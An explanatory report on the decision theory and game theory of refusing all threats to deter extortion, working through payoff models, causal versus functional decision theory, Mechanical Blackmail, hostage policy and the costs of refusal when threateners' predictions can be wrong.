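# Refusing all threats as a policy to deter extortion

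## Threats, demands and a policy of refusal

Extortion is trying to get something from another party by threatening to harm them. The threatened party can judge each demand as it comes or decide beforehand on one answer for all of them. The strictest such answer is a refuse-all policy, which is a settled disposition to refuse every demand that comes with a threat, whatever the stakes.

A threatener who expects the target to refuse has nothing to gain from making the threat. A target known to refuse all threats should therefore face few or none, so the policy seems to have no downside. Governments use this reasoning when they announce that they will not pay ransoms to terrorists. Decision theorists and game theorists have debated a more abstract version of the argument, partly because the policy seems to require a rational agent to refuse a threat even when, at that moment, giving in would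 leave her better off.

The threatener is the party who says it will cause harm unless it gets what it demands, and the target is the party who has to respond. Much of the literature uses "blackmail" where "extortion" would be more exact. *Blackmail / Extortion*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines blackmail as a threat to reveal information about someone and extortion as the general case, which is the subject of this report.

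A threat here means a declared intention to do some harm, which the threatener would not otherwise choose to do, unless the target meets a demand. Philosophers dispute where threats end and offers begin. In Kiener's *Coercion*, a threat proposes to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer proposes to make them better off. Which one a proposal is can therefore depend on what the outcome is compared with. In Robert Nozick's 1969 example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes one day to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. That is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Anyone who means to refuse threats and still accept offers needs a way to tell them apart, and threateners have an interest in blurring the distinction.

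Nozick also held that one person coerces another only if the second gives way, and does so partly to make the threatened harm less likely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains. On this account, nobody can coerce a person who consistently refuses, but they can still hurt her badly. Questions about refusal are therefore more about threats and carrying them out than about coercion.

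### A game in three steps

Tobias Baumann, who writes about how future conflicts could cause suffering on a very large scale, gives an example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar the same. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000.

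Baumann lays out the order of moves in a companion post, *Factors of extortion scenarios*. First, the threatener decides whether to make a demand. If there is a demand, the target gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the harm.

Six symbols describe this game. The demand is d, here $1,000, and the harm to the target is H, here $10,000. Carrying out the threat costs the threatener k, here $500. The threatener also loses c by making the threat, which might be time spent preparing or damage to their reputation. Baumann leaves c out of the example for simplicity, so it is zero for Alice. The probability the threatener assigns to the target paying is p, and the probability that the threatener carries out the harm after a refusal is x.

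| Outcome | Alice ends with | Bob ends with | Threatener's change | Target's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | d − c | −d |
| Threat, Bob refuses, no harm follows | $10,000 | $10,000 | −c | 0 |
| Threat, Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 | −k − c | −H |

Compared with the bottom row, paying looks like an ordinary bargain, since both parties prefer it to the destruction of Bob's money. Baumann points out that the payoffs have the same structure as haggling over gains from trade. The difference appears only in comparison with the top row, because Bob would have kept his $1,000 if Alice had no button or had never mentioned it.

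The way to solve a game like this is to start at the end. Suppose Bob has refused. Alice can press the button and finish with $9,500, or leave it alone and keep $10,000. If she cares only about her money, she leaves it alone. Bob can work this out at the second step, so he refuses and loses nothing. Alice can work that out at the first step, and sees that a threat would bring her nothing; if making one cost her even a little, she would do better to keep quiet. Game theorists call this backward induction. Its verdict is that between two clear-headed people, each sure that the other is clear-headed, the threat never happens. (The verdict depends on k being above zero. If Alice gained something from Bob's ruin, she would press.)

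The same table has another stable pattern, though. Suppose Alice plans to threaten Bob and to press the button if he refuses, and Bob plans to pay. Given Alice's plan, Bob does best by paying, since $9,000 is better than nothing. Given Bob's plan, Alice does best by threatening, and she loses nothing by planning to press because she never has to do it. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. Backward induction rules it out because Alice would not choose to press the button if Bob refused.

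So much depends on timing and on whether Alice can make a binding commitment. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, observes that reducing a game to one simultaneous choice of complete plans tends to hide both. He also reports that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build the later theory, credited Thomas Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

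### Why a target might pay

Extortionists do get paid, and the simplest explanation is that their targets put x above zero. Bob may suspect that Alice is spiteful, has a reputation to protect, or has arranged things so that she cannot back down. He loses d if he pays and H with probability x if he refuses, which is xH on average, so he does better by paying whenever x is greater than d/H.

With Baumann's numbers that threshold is one in ten, so Bob can have reason to pay even if he thinks Alice probably won't press the button. Baumann also considers other demands backed by the same button. If Alice asked for $10, a one in a thousand chance that she would press it would be enough to make paying the better choice. If she asked for $9,000, Bob should refuse unless he thought she was at least 90 per cent likely to press it. Modest demands backed by enormous harms are therefore the hard cases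 for anyone who wants to refuse, because paying can be the better choice even when the threat is barely believable.

A threat or refusal is credible when the other party believes the agent would follow through on it. A commitment is a step that makes a later action certain or very likely, even if the agent would by then prefer a different one. Credibility and commitment often go together, but either can occur alone. A hidden timer on the button would commit Alice but would not make her credible, because the other party would not know about it. She could also be credible without any commitment if she bluffed well.

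Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, groups the ways of making a commitment credible under three headings: reducing one's freedom of action, manipulating future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Alice could use any of them. To reduce her freedom of action, she could put the button on a timer that only a $1,000 transfer from Bob will stop, and show him the timer. To change her future payoffs, she could give $600 to a third party who will return it only if Bob pays or she presses. If Bob then refused, she would finish with $9,500 if she pressed and $9,400 if she did not, so she would press, and Bob can work this out too. If he pays, she gets her full deposit back. To manipulate risk, she could use a faulty timer with only a one-in-five chance of going off, which would still be enough because it is above the one-in-ten threshold.

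The three-step game suggests that a threat can be credible without hurting the target more than the threatener. At the last step, Alice compares pressing with not pressing, and Bob's loss does not enter into it. Slantchev counts the contrary claim as a common mistake, but Baumann leans towards it. Baumann suggests that Alice's threat would lack credibility if the button destroyed all of her money along with Bob's, though he admits that he sees no fundamental obstacle to its working. Without a commitment, a threat to press a button that costs her $500 is no more believable than if the button costs her $10,000, while an unstoppable timer makes both threats believable. A larger k does make commitment more expensive. If pressing costs Alice $10,000, the deposit has to be more than $10,000, which is more than she has, and she would lose far more if she had misjudged Bob.

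Bob can commit himself too. For example, Baumann mentions that a possible target could announce publicly that she will never give in, so that paying would damage her reputation as well as cost her money.

### The act and the policy

So far we have considered what Bob should do once he has been threatened. A refuse-all policy settles his response before any threat is made. An act is what someone does on one occasion, whereas a policy, in the sense used in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), is a map from observations to actions. It fixes in advance what the agent will do in response to each observation she might make, including those she may never make.

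We naturally judge an act ex post, after the threat has come, and a policy ex ante, before anyone knows whether a threat will come. Suppose that Alice's timer is running and reliable, and that Bob knows this. Ex post, he can pay and keep $9,000 or refuse and keep nothing. Ex ante, it also matters whether Alice would have started the timer at all if she had expected him to refuse.

Soares and Fallenstein built a case in which the two judgements plainly conflict. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of its source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. He has also written a computer virus which, once released, will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent wires him $100 million within a day. He is very averse to risk, and will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out,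 paying costs the agent $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so at that point it should pay. But the researcher won't release the virus if the agent would refuse, so an agent that would refuse loses nothing. Refusing is therefore the better policy, even though it is the worse act once the virus is out. This result depends heavily on the example's assumptions, since a worse predictor or a bolder researcher might release the virus anyway.

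Decision theories differ over which judgement should guide the agent facing the threat. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the standard view among academic decision theorists, she should choose the act with the best causal effects, given what has already happened. Refusing cannot undo the virus's release, so a CDT agent pays. But Soares and Fallenstein stress that someone who used CDT beforehand to decide what sort of agent to build for this situation would build one that refuses.

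In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a rival theory, functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. They compare an agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. An FDT agent facing a threatener who has predicted her therefore asks what he would have done if he had foreseen a refusal.

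An updateless agent picks the policy that looked best before she saw her present evidence, then does what that policy prescribes given that evidence. In the virus case, she reasons that the best policy was to refuse on seeing the virus, so she refuses when she sees it. Updatelessness is separate from the idea about predictors, since a version of CDT can be updateless, but the two combine easily. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT that also chooses among whole policies.

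If Alice's timer is running and Bob refuses, he loses $10,000 to save $1,000, whichever of these theories he holds. Bob can argue that people who refuse threats don't often receive them. Whether that is true, and whether it is enough to make refusal the better policy, depends on what Alice knows about him and what sort of threatener she is.

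## Why an agent predicted to refuse is not worth threatening

Before she says anything to Bob, Alice has to decide whether a threat is worth making. She gains d if he pays, which she expects with probability p. If he refuses, she loses k with probability x, and making the threat costs her c either way. Her average gain from threatening is therefore p·d − c − (1 − p)·x·k, and her gain from keeping quiet is zero. So a threat pays only if

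p·d > c + (1 − p)·x·k

The left side is what Alice can expect to collect. The right side is what she can expect to lose: the cost of making the threat, plus the cost of pressing the button multiplied by the chance that things come to that. Solving for p gives the lowest probability of payment that would make the threat worthwhile:

p > (c + x·k) / (d + x·k)

In the example, Alice demands $1,000 and loses $500 if she presses. If the threat costs nothing to make (c = 0) and she will use a reliable timer (x = 1), the threshold is 500/1,500, or one third. At that threshold she would break even, because she would collect $1,000 a third of the time and lose $500 the other two thirds.

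The table sets Alice's threshold beside Bob's, d/H, for three demands backed by the same button.

| Demand | Paying is better for Bob if the chance that Alice presses is above | Threatening is better for Alice if the chance that Bob pays is above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.1% | 98% |
| $1,000 | 10% | 33% |
| $9,000 | 90% | 5% |

Larger demands are easier for Bob to refuse but harder for him to deter. A demand for $10 is the hardest to refuse once it has arrived, but Alice would be risking $500 to gain $10, so she has to be almost certain that he will pay before she threatens him. If she thought he would refuse even one time in twenty, she would do better to leave him alone. A demand for $9,000 is worth trying even if she thinks he is unlikely to pay, because she could gain far more than the $500 she risks.

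Bob can therefore sometimes deter Alice without being certain to refuse. A demand for $1,000 isn't worth making if she thinks he is more than two-thirds likely to refuse. Refusing every threat is more than this requires, but Bob would have to know Alice's costs to work out the lowest chance of refusal that would deter her.

Anything that makes carrying out the threat more expensive also raises Alice's threshold. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. She then needs to be more than 71 per cent sure that he will pay the $1,000, up from one third. But if she carries out the threat, pressing his button raises Bob's total loss to $11,000.

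Suppose Alice is sure Bob will refuse. Then p is zero, so the left side of the condition is zero and her average gain is −c − x·k. The core of the argument for refusing all threats is that she can then lose by threatening him but cannot gain.

Alice's condition does not include H, the harm to Bob. A bigger threat helps her only by making Bob more likely to pay, so if he will refuse whatever the stakes, she gains nothing by raising them. If he refused only threats to destroy $8,000 or less, for example, anyone who knew this would know how large a threat to make.

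### Threats that cost nothing

When p is zero, Alice's loss comes entirely from c and x·k. Both are also zero if she loses nothing by making the threat and doesn't intend to press the button. The condition then becomes p·d > 0, so any chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile, even one in a million. If there is no chance, she gets nothing either way, and Bob's refusal leaves her indifferent between threatening him and keeping quiet.

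Such bluffs are a real possibility, since x is zero whenever Alice cares only about her money and cannot commit herself. Baumann suggests that targets might ignore threats from agents who follow pure CDT, since such agents may be unable to commit to carrying them out.

Bob loses nothing when he refuses a bluff, and if he refuses every threat, he doesn't have to work out which ones are bluffs. The policy deters serious threateners most, because Alice's expected loss from threatening a known refuser is c + x·k, which rises with the probability that she will follow through. An agent with this policy might therefore still receive many empty threats.

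Deterring those as well requires that the threatener lose something just by making the threat. Baumann mentions that a target might punish threats even when nobody carries them out, and that a threatener may lose the chance to trade with the target later. He also thinks the possibility of retaliation, such as prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. If making a threat cost Alice $50 on average, a bluff for $1,000 would be worth trying only if she thought Bob had more than a 5 per cent chance of paying.

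### Mechanical Blackmail

So far p has been Alice's estimate, which could be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a threatener whose predictions are never wrong in a problem they call Mechanical Blackmail, a variant of Soares and Fallenstein's computer virus case. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his target. He has written a program that will publish it on the internet, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, nothing can stop it except a payment of $1,000 from the target within 24 hours. Starting the program also sends the target a letter demanding the payment.

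The blackmailer wants the $1,000 but doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he starts the program only if he predicts that the target would pay on receiving the letter. He needn't be unusually timid to behave like this, because he is risking a thousand times what he hopes to gain. The program carries out the threat automatically, so x is 1. With d at $1,000 and k at $1,000,000, he needs to be about 99.9 per cent sure of payment, even if the threat costs nothing to make.

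Paying is also much more tempting here than in the virus case, because the demand is a thousandth of the harm rather than two thirds.

As in the virus case, a target who follows CDT pays once she receives the letter, because the program is already running and she would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), the main traditional rival to CDT, also pays, but for a different reason. Under EDT, she chooses the act she would most like to learn she had chosen. Once she has the letter, news that she will pay implies a loss of $1,000, and news that she will refuse implies a loss of $1,000,000. The blackmailer sends the letter to both agents because he can predict their reasoning.

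An FDT agent, whom Yudkowsky and Soares call Fiona, considers what her decision procedure returns when it is given a blackmail letter, since this settles both what she does and what the blackmailer predicted. She compares two hypothetical worlds:

- In one, the procedure returns "pay". The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. The probability that she receives a letter is close to 1, and she loses $1,000.
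- In the other, the procedure returns "refuse". If she received a letter she would almost certainly lose $1,000,000, but the blackmailer foresees the refusal, so the probability that she receives one is close to zero.

She prefers to lose nothing, so her procedure returns "refuse". The blackmailer predicts this and leaves her alone.

| What the target would do with a letter | What the blackmailer does | Target's change | Blackmailer's change |
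|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Starts the program | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Refuse | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The table has no row for a target who refuses and loses $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents give that outcome great weight when they decide to pay, but it never occurs, because a perfect predictor doesn't threaten a target who would refuse. Fiona therefore never has to carry out her policy, though doing so would be extremely expensive.

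Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fiona does respond to the letter in her hand, though she may seem to ignore it, because she learns from it which of her procedure's outputs she is now choosing. Without a letter, she would be choosing what the procedure returns when there is no letter. But she does not treat the letter as fixed when she imagines deciding differently, since with a different decision she might never have seen it. Many decision theorists find this hard to accept, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the orthodox view that someone like Fiona is better off because she is irrational.

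The blackmailer does not care which theory his target holds. If he could predict that a stubborn person would refuse, he would leave her alone for the same reason he leaves Fiona alone. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, not on how she reached her decision, and they claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they have been able to construct. They admit that they have no precise definition of fairness, so their claim rests on examples rather than a proof.

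The same paper contains a case called XOR blackmail, in which an honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will not pay. This is not extortion, because he doesn't threaten to do anything and her answer doesn't affect whether she has termites.

### Binding oneself to refuse

An agent does not have to accept FDT to want to be someone who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT and EDT agents would both pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse. Suppose a CDT agent hears about the blackmailer before he predicts her response. If she does nothing, he will predict that she pays, and she will lose $1,000. If she binds herself, she will cause him to predict a refusal and leave her alone. By her own theory, binding herself is therefore worth up to $1,000.

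In practice, a CDT agent needs some device to hold her to refusing, while an FDT agent does not. Without one, the CDT agent would change her mind on opening the letter, and the blackmailer would know that she would.

CDT's support for the policy depends on timing, however, as Soares and Fallenstein show with a variant of the virus case called Retro Blackmail. The researcher already has a copy of the artificial agent's original source code. Before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent gets a chance to modify itself so that it will refuse. He knows about this chance and uses the copied code to predict whether the agent will take it. An agent that would take it is safe, because he would foresee the modification and not release the virus.

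A CDT agent turns down the chance to modify itself to refuse. Doing so now cannot affect a copy that somebody has already made, so the agent reasons that the modification won't change whether the researcher releases the virus. If he does release it, an agent bound to refuse will lose $150 million when it could have paid $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent certain of the attack would be willing to pay $49 million to avoid the modification. Even the updateless version of CDT pays the researcher in this case.

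The result depends on the researcher basing his prediction on the copy alone. If he could watch the agent modify itself, the modification would cause him to change his prediction, so a CDT agent would want to modify itself. For someone who accepts CDT, then, the case for a refuse-all policy is strongest when she can adopt it openly and before threateners have predicted how she will respond. A government that passes a law against paying ransoms is in roughly this position.

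### What the argument assumes about the threatener

In Mechanical Blackmail the target's disposition to refuse protects her completely. That result relies on five assumptions about the threatener:

1. He has a view about what this particular target would do. Someone who sends the same demand to ten thousand strangers has only a view about the average stranger, and one person's resolve hardly changes it.
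2. His view is correct. If he mistakes a refuser for a payer, he will make the threat, and how much this matters depends on how often he makes such mistakes.
3. He acts on his view. A threatener who is furious, or who is following an employer's orders, may know perfectly well that the target will refuse and make the threat anyway.
4. He loses by carrying out the threat. If he would gain from it, k is negative, and the threat can be worthwhile even if he is sure that the target will refuse.
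5. He has not already bound himself to threaten and to follow through. If he has, the target's disposition comes too late to influence him.

The assumption that carrying out a threat harms the threatener holds in many cases. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, treats it as a general feature of threats. He observes that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out would harm the threatener or be irrational, so the threatener has to make them plausible enough to the victim. The prospect of this harm also gives the threatener a reason to avoid targets who won't give in.

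The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail cannot stop his program once he has set it up, but he predicts the target's response first and would not have set it up if he had predicted a refusal. The program makes his threat credible, but his decision to threaten still depends on what he expects the target to do. A blackmailer who set the program to run on a certain date before he knew anything about his target would be a committed threatener, and Fiona's reasoning would no longer protect her from him.

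Economists who study terrorism independently reached a similar list. In *Terrorism & game theory*, Sandler and Arce (2003) find the same argument behind the US policy of never negotiating with hostage-takers. They say the argument must be missing something, because terrorists still take hostages and even the firmest governments have broken their pledge. The Reagan administration, for example, traded arms for the release of three captives in 1985 and 1986.

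Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, modelled hostage-taking as a game in which the government first decides how much to spend on protection. The more it spends, the more likely an attempt is to fail. The terrorists then weigh their chances of capturing someone and of winning concessions, and attack if they expect to gain overall. Sandler and Arce report that, in this model, a no-negotiation policy works only under four conditions: the terrorists believe the government's pledge, information is complete, the terrorists gain only from successful negotiation, and the government spends enough on protection to prevent them from capturing anyone. Sandler and Arce consider all four doubtful in practice.

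The condition about incomplete information matters because a government making a pledge doesn't know whom the terrorists will capture. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, the target knows from the start that refusing would cost her $1,000,000. If the captive is important enough, refusing may be worse than giving in, and the government may come to regret its pledge. Terrorists who foresee this will put p above zero and have a reason to look for important captives.

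The condition about protection is stricter than the simple argument seems to require. If q is the probability that the terrorists capture someone, they can expect to collect q·p·d, which is zero if they never capture anyone or if the government never gives in. So even a successful kidnapping is a waste of effort for terrorists who want only concessions and are sure they won't get any. Protection matters when they have some hope of concessions or want something else. Sandler and Arce note that a fanatical group may believe the pledge completely and still attack, because even a failed operation can bring it publicity or martyrs.

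## What refusal costs when predictions can be wrong

Fiona's policy of refusing costs her nothing in Mechanical Blackmail because the blackmailer never misjudges her. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who occasionally makes mistakes. He has a 0.09 per cent chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay and starting the program. If Fiona would pay, she always gets a letter and loses $1,000. If she would refuse, she gets a letter 0.09 per cent of the time and then loses $1,000,000, an average loss of $900. So she refuses, even after a letter arrives and she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will lose her $1,000,000.

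A slightly worse predictor would change Fiona's answer. The two policies cost the same when the error rate is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or 0.1 per cent, and above that rate she does better by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that she should pay if the blackmailer errs often enough, but their example rate of 0.011 per cent must be a slip, because at that rate refusing costs only $110 on average and by their own reasoning she should refuse. Their conclusion fits an error rate of 0.11 per cent, at which refusing costs $1,100.

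FDT is therefore not a policy of refusing all threats. Fiona refuses a blackmailer who errs 9 times in 10,000 but pays one who errs 11 times in 10,000. A target with a refuse-all policy would refuse both.

### The break-even rule

The same comparison works for other threats. Let r be the share of would-be threateners who would threaten a known refuser and then carry out the threat. They may do so because they misjudge her, because they committed themselves before they knew anything about her, or because they like doing harm. If all would-be threateners would threaten a known payer, then each one she meets costs her d if she is a payer and rH on average if she is a refuser. Refusing is cheaper if

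r < d/H

Bob breaks even when r is 10 per cent. Suppose he will meet one of a hundred people, each of whom has a button like Alice's and would demand $1,000 from a known payer. If Bob is known to refuse, 92 of them would leave him alone. Four would wrongly expect him to pay, three have already set timers they can't stop, and one would enjoy ruining him. If all eight would carry out the threat, r is 8 per cent and refusing costs Bob $800 on average, which is less than paying. If eight people misjudged him instead of four, r would be 12 per cent, refusing would cost $1,200 on average, and he would do better as a payer.

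Threateners who back down after a refusal don't count towards r. Some of the people who misjudge Bob might well back down, but he shouldn't assume they all would. *Credible Threats* (2025) reports experimental evidence that communicating threats led to higher rates of costly punishment, so stating a threat may make people more willing to carry it out.

The threshold d/H also appeared in the three-step game, where Bob compared it with x, the probability that Alice presses the button after he refuses. The probability r also depends on whether the threat comes at all. If e is the probability that a would-be threatener threatens a known refuser, then r = e·x. Since r can't be larger than x, refusing is the better policy whenever it is the better act after a threat has arrived. When x is above d/H but e·x is below it, refusing is still the better policy, even though it is the worse act once a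 threat has arrived. For instance, if Alice's timer is reliable, x is 1, so Bob will regret his policy whenever he receives a threat, but it was still the better policy if fewer than one in ten would-be threateners would have threatened him.

The rule assumes that a threatener always threatens people who would pay. If he mistakes payers for refusers as often as he mistakes refusers for payers, he will leave some payers alone, which slightly lowers the expected loss from paying. With an error rate of ε in both directions, the expected loss is (1 − ε)d for a payer and εH for a refuser, so the break-even error rate is d/(d + H). For Bob, that is about 9.1 per cent instead of 10.

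Other considerations favour refusal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in may cost far more than the demand if it encourages others to make threats. If each payment led to two further demands of the same size, paying would cost Bob $3,000 and his break-even point would rise to 30 per cent. A known payer may also face larger demands. If Bob pays whenever paying is cheaper than losing everything, Alice could use a reliable timer to demand $9,900 instead of $1,000 and still get it. Against demands of that size, refusing is the better policy unless almost everyone making them would carry out the threat anyway.

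### Why catastrophic threats are the hardest case

The break-even value of r falls as the harm grows relative to the demand. The last column of the table shows the average loss from refusing if one in a hundred would-be threateners would harm a known refuser.

| Harm | Refusing is cheaper if r is below | Average cost of refusing if r is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the demand | 10% | One tenth of the demand |
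| 1,000 times the demand | 0.1% | 10 times the demand |
| 1,000,000 times the demand | 0.0001% | 10,000 times the demand |

When the harm is a million times the demand, the policy has to deter all but one in a million of the people who might make the threat. That would be hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that r is below 10 per cent, an observer would need to see 29 would-be threateners in a row do no harm to known refusers. For 0.1 per cent the number is about 3,000, and for one in a million it is about 3 million. Catastrophic threats are too rare to provide that many cases, and someone who considers a threat and drops the idea usually leaves no record.

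Larger demands can't always justify the policy either, because targets can't pay more than they have. If Bob owns $10,000 and someone threatens him with a harm he considers as bad as losing $10 million, the ratio of demand to harm, d/H, is at most 0.1 per cent.

A high cost of carrying out the threat does help against people who only want to be paid. A threatener who risks far more than he demands, as Alice does when she demands $10, will threaten a determined refuser only if he greatly overestimates her chance of paying. If pressing the button cost Alice only $10 and she demanded $1,000, a 1 per cent chance of payment would be enough to make the threat worthwhile, and she could easily overestimate a refuser's chance of paying by one percentage point. A refuser is therefore worst off when a threat would harm her enormously but cost the threatener little to carry out.

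*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, defends refusal with an example about ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. An attack takes effort and risks trouble with the police, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. Once in a trillion trillion times he is wrong, and a company that refuses loses its data. The post accepts this loss because the policy of refusing protects the company in all the other cases.

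At that error rate, the break-even rule clearly supports refusing. Even if the data were worth a billion dollars, the company should refuse as long as the extortionist misjudges fewer than one refuser in ten million. But no human extortionist predicts that well. If he misjudged one in a thousand, refusing would cost the company a million dollars on average, compared with $100 for paying.

The post objects to thought experiments in which one payoff dwarfs the other, such as Schwarz's case of a blackmailer who threatens ruin unless his victim pays $1, because huge stakes tempt people to choose the safe option out of fear. This objection is reasonable if the predictor is perfect, because r is then zero and the size of the harm makes no difference. With an imperfect predictor, though, the ratio of harm to demand determines which policy loses less, and people who want to pay the $1 may be responding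 sensibly to the chance that the predictor is less reliable than they are told.

The post also proposes a version of FDT in which the agent weighs a supposed link between her decision and a prediction by the probability that the link is real. Let q be the probability that the threatener's choice depends on the target's policy, and suppose that otherwise he threatens her whatever her policy is and carries out the threat if she refuses. Even if he makes no mistakes when the link is real, her expected loss from refusing is (1 − q)H. Refusing is therefore better than paying for Bob only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that his policy affects the threatener's choice. If the harm were a thousand times the demand, he would have to be 99.9 per cent sure.

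The link can fail when the prediction rests on who the target is, as in the post's example of a predictor who looks only at whether someone is Scottish or English. It also fails when someone sends the same demand to ten thousand strangers.

### When refusers look like payers

If a threatener can't tell refusers from payers, the best he can do is use the share of payers in the whole group as p. Stuart Armstrong describes a case like this in *Blackmail, continued*, a 2014 post on LessWrong. American prosecutors, he writes, often pile up charges and threaten an enormous sentence so that the accused will accept a lesser charge and avoid a trial. For this to work, they occasionally have to try someone who rejects the offer and punish him severely. A defendant who announces that he will never accept such an offer doesn't become immune, and may simply volunteer to be the example. (One reader questioned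 whether it is blackmail at all to threaten someone with charges that the law allows.)

Armstrong's refusers follow updateless decision theory (UDT). He says that if everyone did, nobody would make the threats. In the comments, one reader suggested that UDT agents could form a group and signal their membership. Another replied that this works only if they are a significant share of the population, and that 10 UDT agents among 1,000 agents who follow causal decision theory would still be vulnerable.

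Suppose that Alice meets this crowd, that the CDT agents will pay, and that she can't tell who is who. She puts p at 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent, and she needs only 33 per cent for threats to break even. If she threatens all of them with reliable timers, she collects $1,000,000 from the payers and spends $5,000 ruining the refusers. Each payer loses $1,000 and each refuser loses $10,000. She would give up only if there were more than 2,000 refusers for every 1,000 payers.

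So r is 1 for any one of the ten. She would save $9,000 by switching to paying, and Alice's behavior would not change. The same is true if the ten reason so similarly that they are in effect making one decision, because Alice will threaten everybody whatever they decide. Armstrong concludes that even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in, and the arithmetic in this case supports his conclusion.

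The answer is different for the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail, who loses $1,000,000 whenever a target refuses. If he threatened the same crowd, he would collect $1,000,000 from the payers and lose $10,000,000 on the refusers. If he can't tell them apart, he leaves all 1,010 alone, and two refusers among the thousand payers would be enough to protect everybody. Whether a minority of refusers is vulnerable therefore depends on how much the blackmailer loses by punishing them. A reader of Armstrong's post made a similar point about prosecutors, who would take notice of refusals only if most defendants credibly signalled that they would refuse, or if punishing those who did became noticeably costly.

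Refusers can even benefit from being harder to tell apart from payers. Suppose the blackmailer learns to recognise every payer but still mistakes one refuser in twenty for a payer. He now collects $1,000,000 and loses only $500,000 on average, so he goes ahead. Each refuser has a 5 per cent chance of losing $1,000,000, an average loss of $50,000, when paying would have cost $1,000. The ten refusers are safe if he can't tell them from payers at all, and refusing is cheaper than paying if he misjudges fewer than one in a thousand of them. They do worst between these extremes, when his predictions are accurate enough to make blackmail profitable but he still mistakes too many of them for payers.

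The extortionist can be careless about predicting who will refuse because refusers are rare. If half the population refused, he would lose money once he misjudged more than one refuser in a thousand.

### Signals that could separate them

Announcing that one refuses threats is a weak signal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that targets have reason to signal that they won't give in even if they would, so a rational threatener should respond only to the strength of the signal. If a signal spares people a demand for $1,000, those who would pay the demand will copy the signal as long as doing so costs them less than $1,000.

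Some signals are harder to copy. A target might let threateners inspect how she makes decisions, or she might have a public record of refusing even when it led to large losses. She could also accept a penalty for paying. If Bob faces a penalty of more than $9,000 for giving Alice her $1,000, refusing becomes his better choice even after the timer has started. Someone who would otherwise pay can adopt this signal without deceiving anyone, because the penalty gives him reason to refuse.

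Even a perfect signal that someone will refuse may not protect them. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a reader noted that if a blackmailer spares known refusers, everyone else may conclude that refusing works. Unless he can convince the payers that he can tell them apart from refusers, he has a reason to punish even the refusers he has correctly identified.

The signal also has to reach someone who will act on it. Another reader compared a typical prosecutor to a simple computer program that threatens many charges, is lenient with anyone who pleads guilty, and seeks a harsh sentence for anyone who doesn't. A signal can't change what such a program does. The reply was that prosecutors follow this script because it works, so they would eventually change it if it stopped working, although a handful of refusers would hardly be enough to make them do so.

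Refusers could instead try to increase their numbers. One proposal in the same discussion is that the whole group should reward the members who would lose least by refusing. Against the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail, these rewards could cost much less than they save. If all 1,000 people were payers, they would lose $1,000,000 in total. They could avoid that loss by persuading two people to become refusers and making sure the blackmailer knew.

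### Different kinds of mistake

A threatener's mistakes about who will pay can be random or biased in one direction. For a given r, both kinds harm a refuser equally on average, but bias is easier to correct. If Alice expects Bob to pay because most people in his position do, evidence about Bob himself may change her mind. Bob can do much less about random mistakes.

Random mistakes can also have the effect of a bias. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortionists look for the target they judge most vulnerable. Suppose Alice makes noisy guesses about a hundred equally determined refusers and threatens the one who seems most likely to pay. She will usually pick the one whose chance of paying she has overestimated most, so even if her guesses are right on average, the one she acts on will usually be too high.

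A threatener can also be right about the target's policy but wrong about how much the target values what is under threat. Imagine that Alice threatens to burn a painting unless Bob pays $1,000. She thinks it is worth $10,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay more than $500 for it. If Bob weighs each threat on its merits, he will refuse because Alice has misjudged his tastes. If he refuses all threats and she burns the painting, he at least loses something worth no more than $500 to him, rather than the $10,000 she assumed.

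The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the painting was his mother's and is worth $50,000 to him. Alice believes she is making a moderate threat, but refusing costs Bob five times what she thinks, and his break-even value of r falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. A refuse-all policy has one advantage here, because a threatener who knows about it can predict that Bob won't pay even if she knows nothing about his values.

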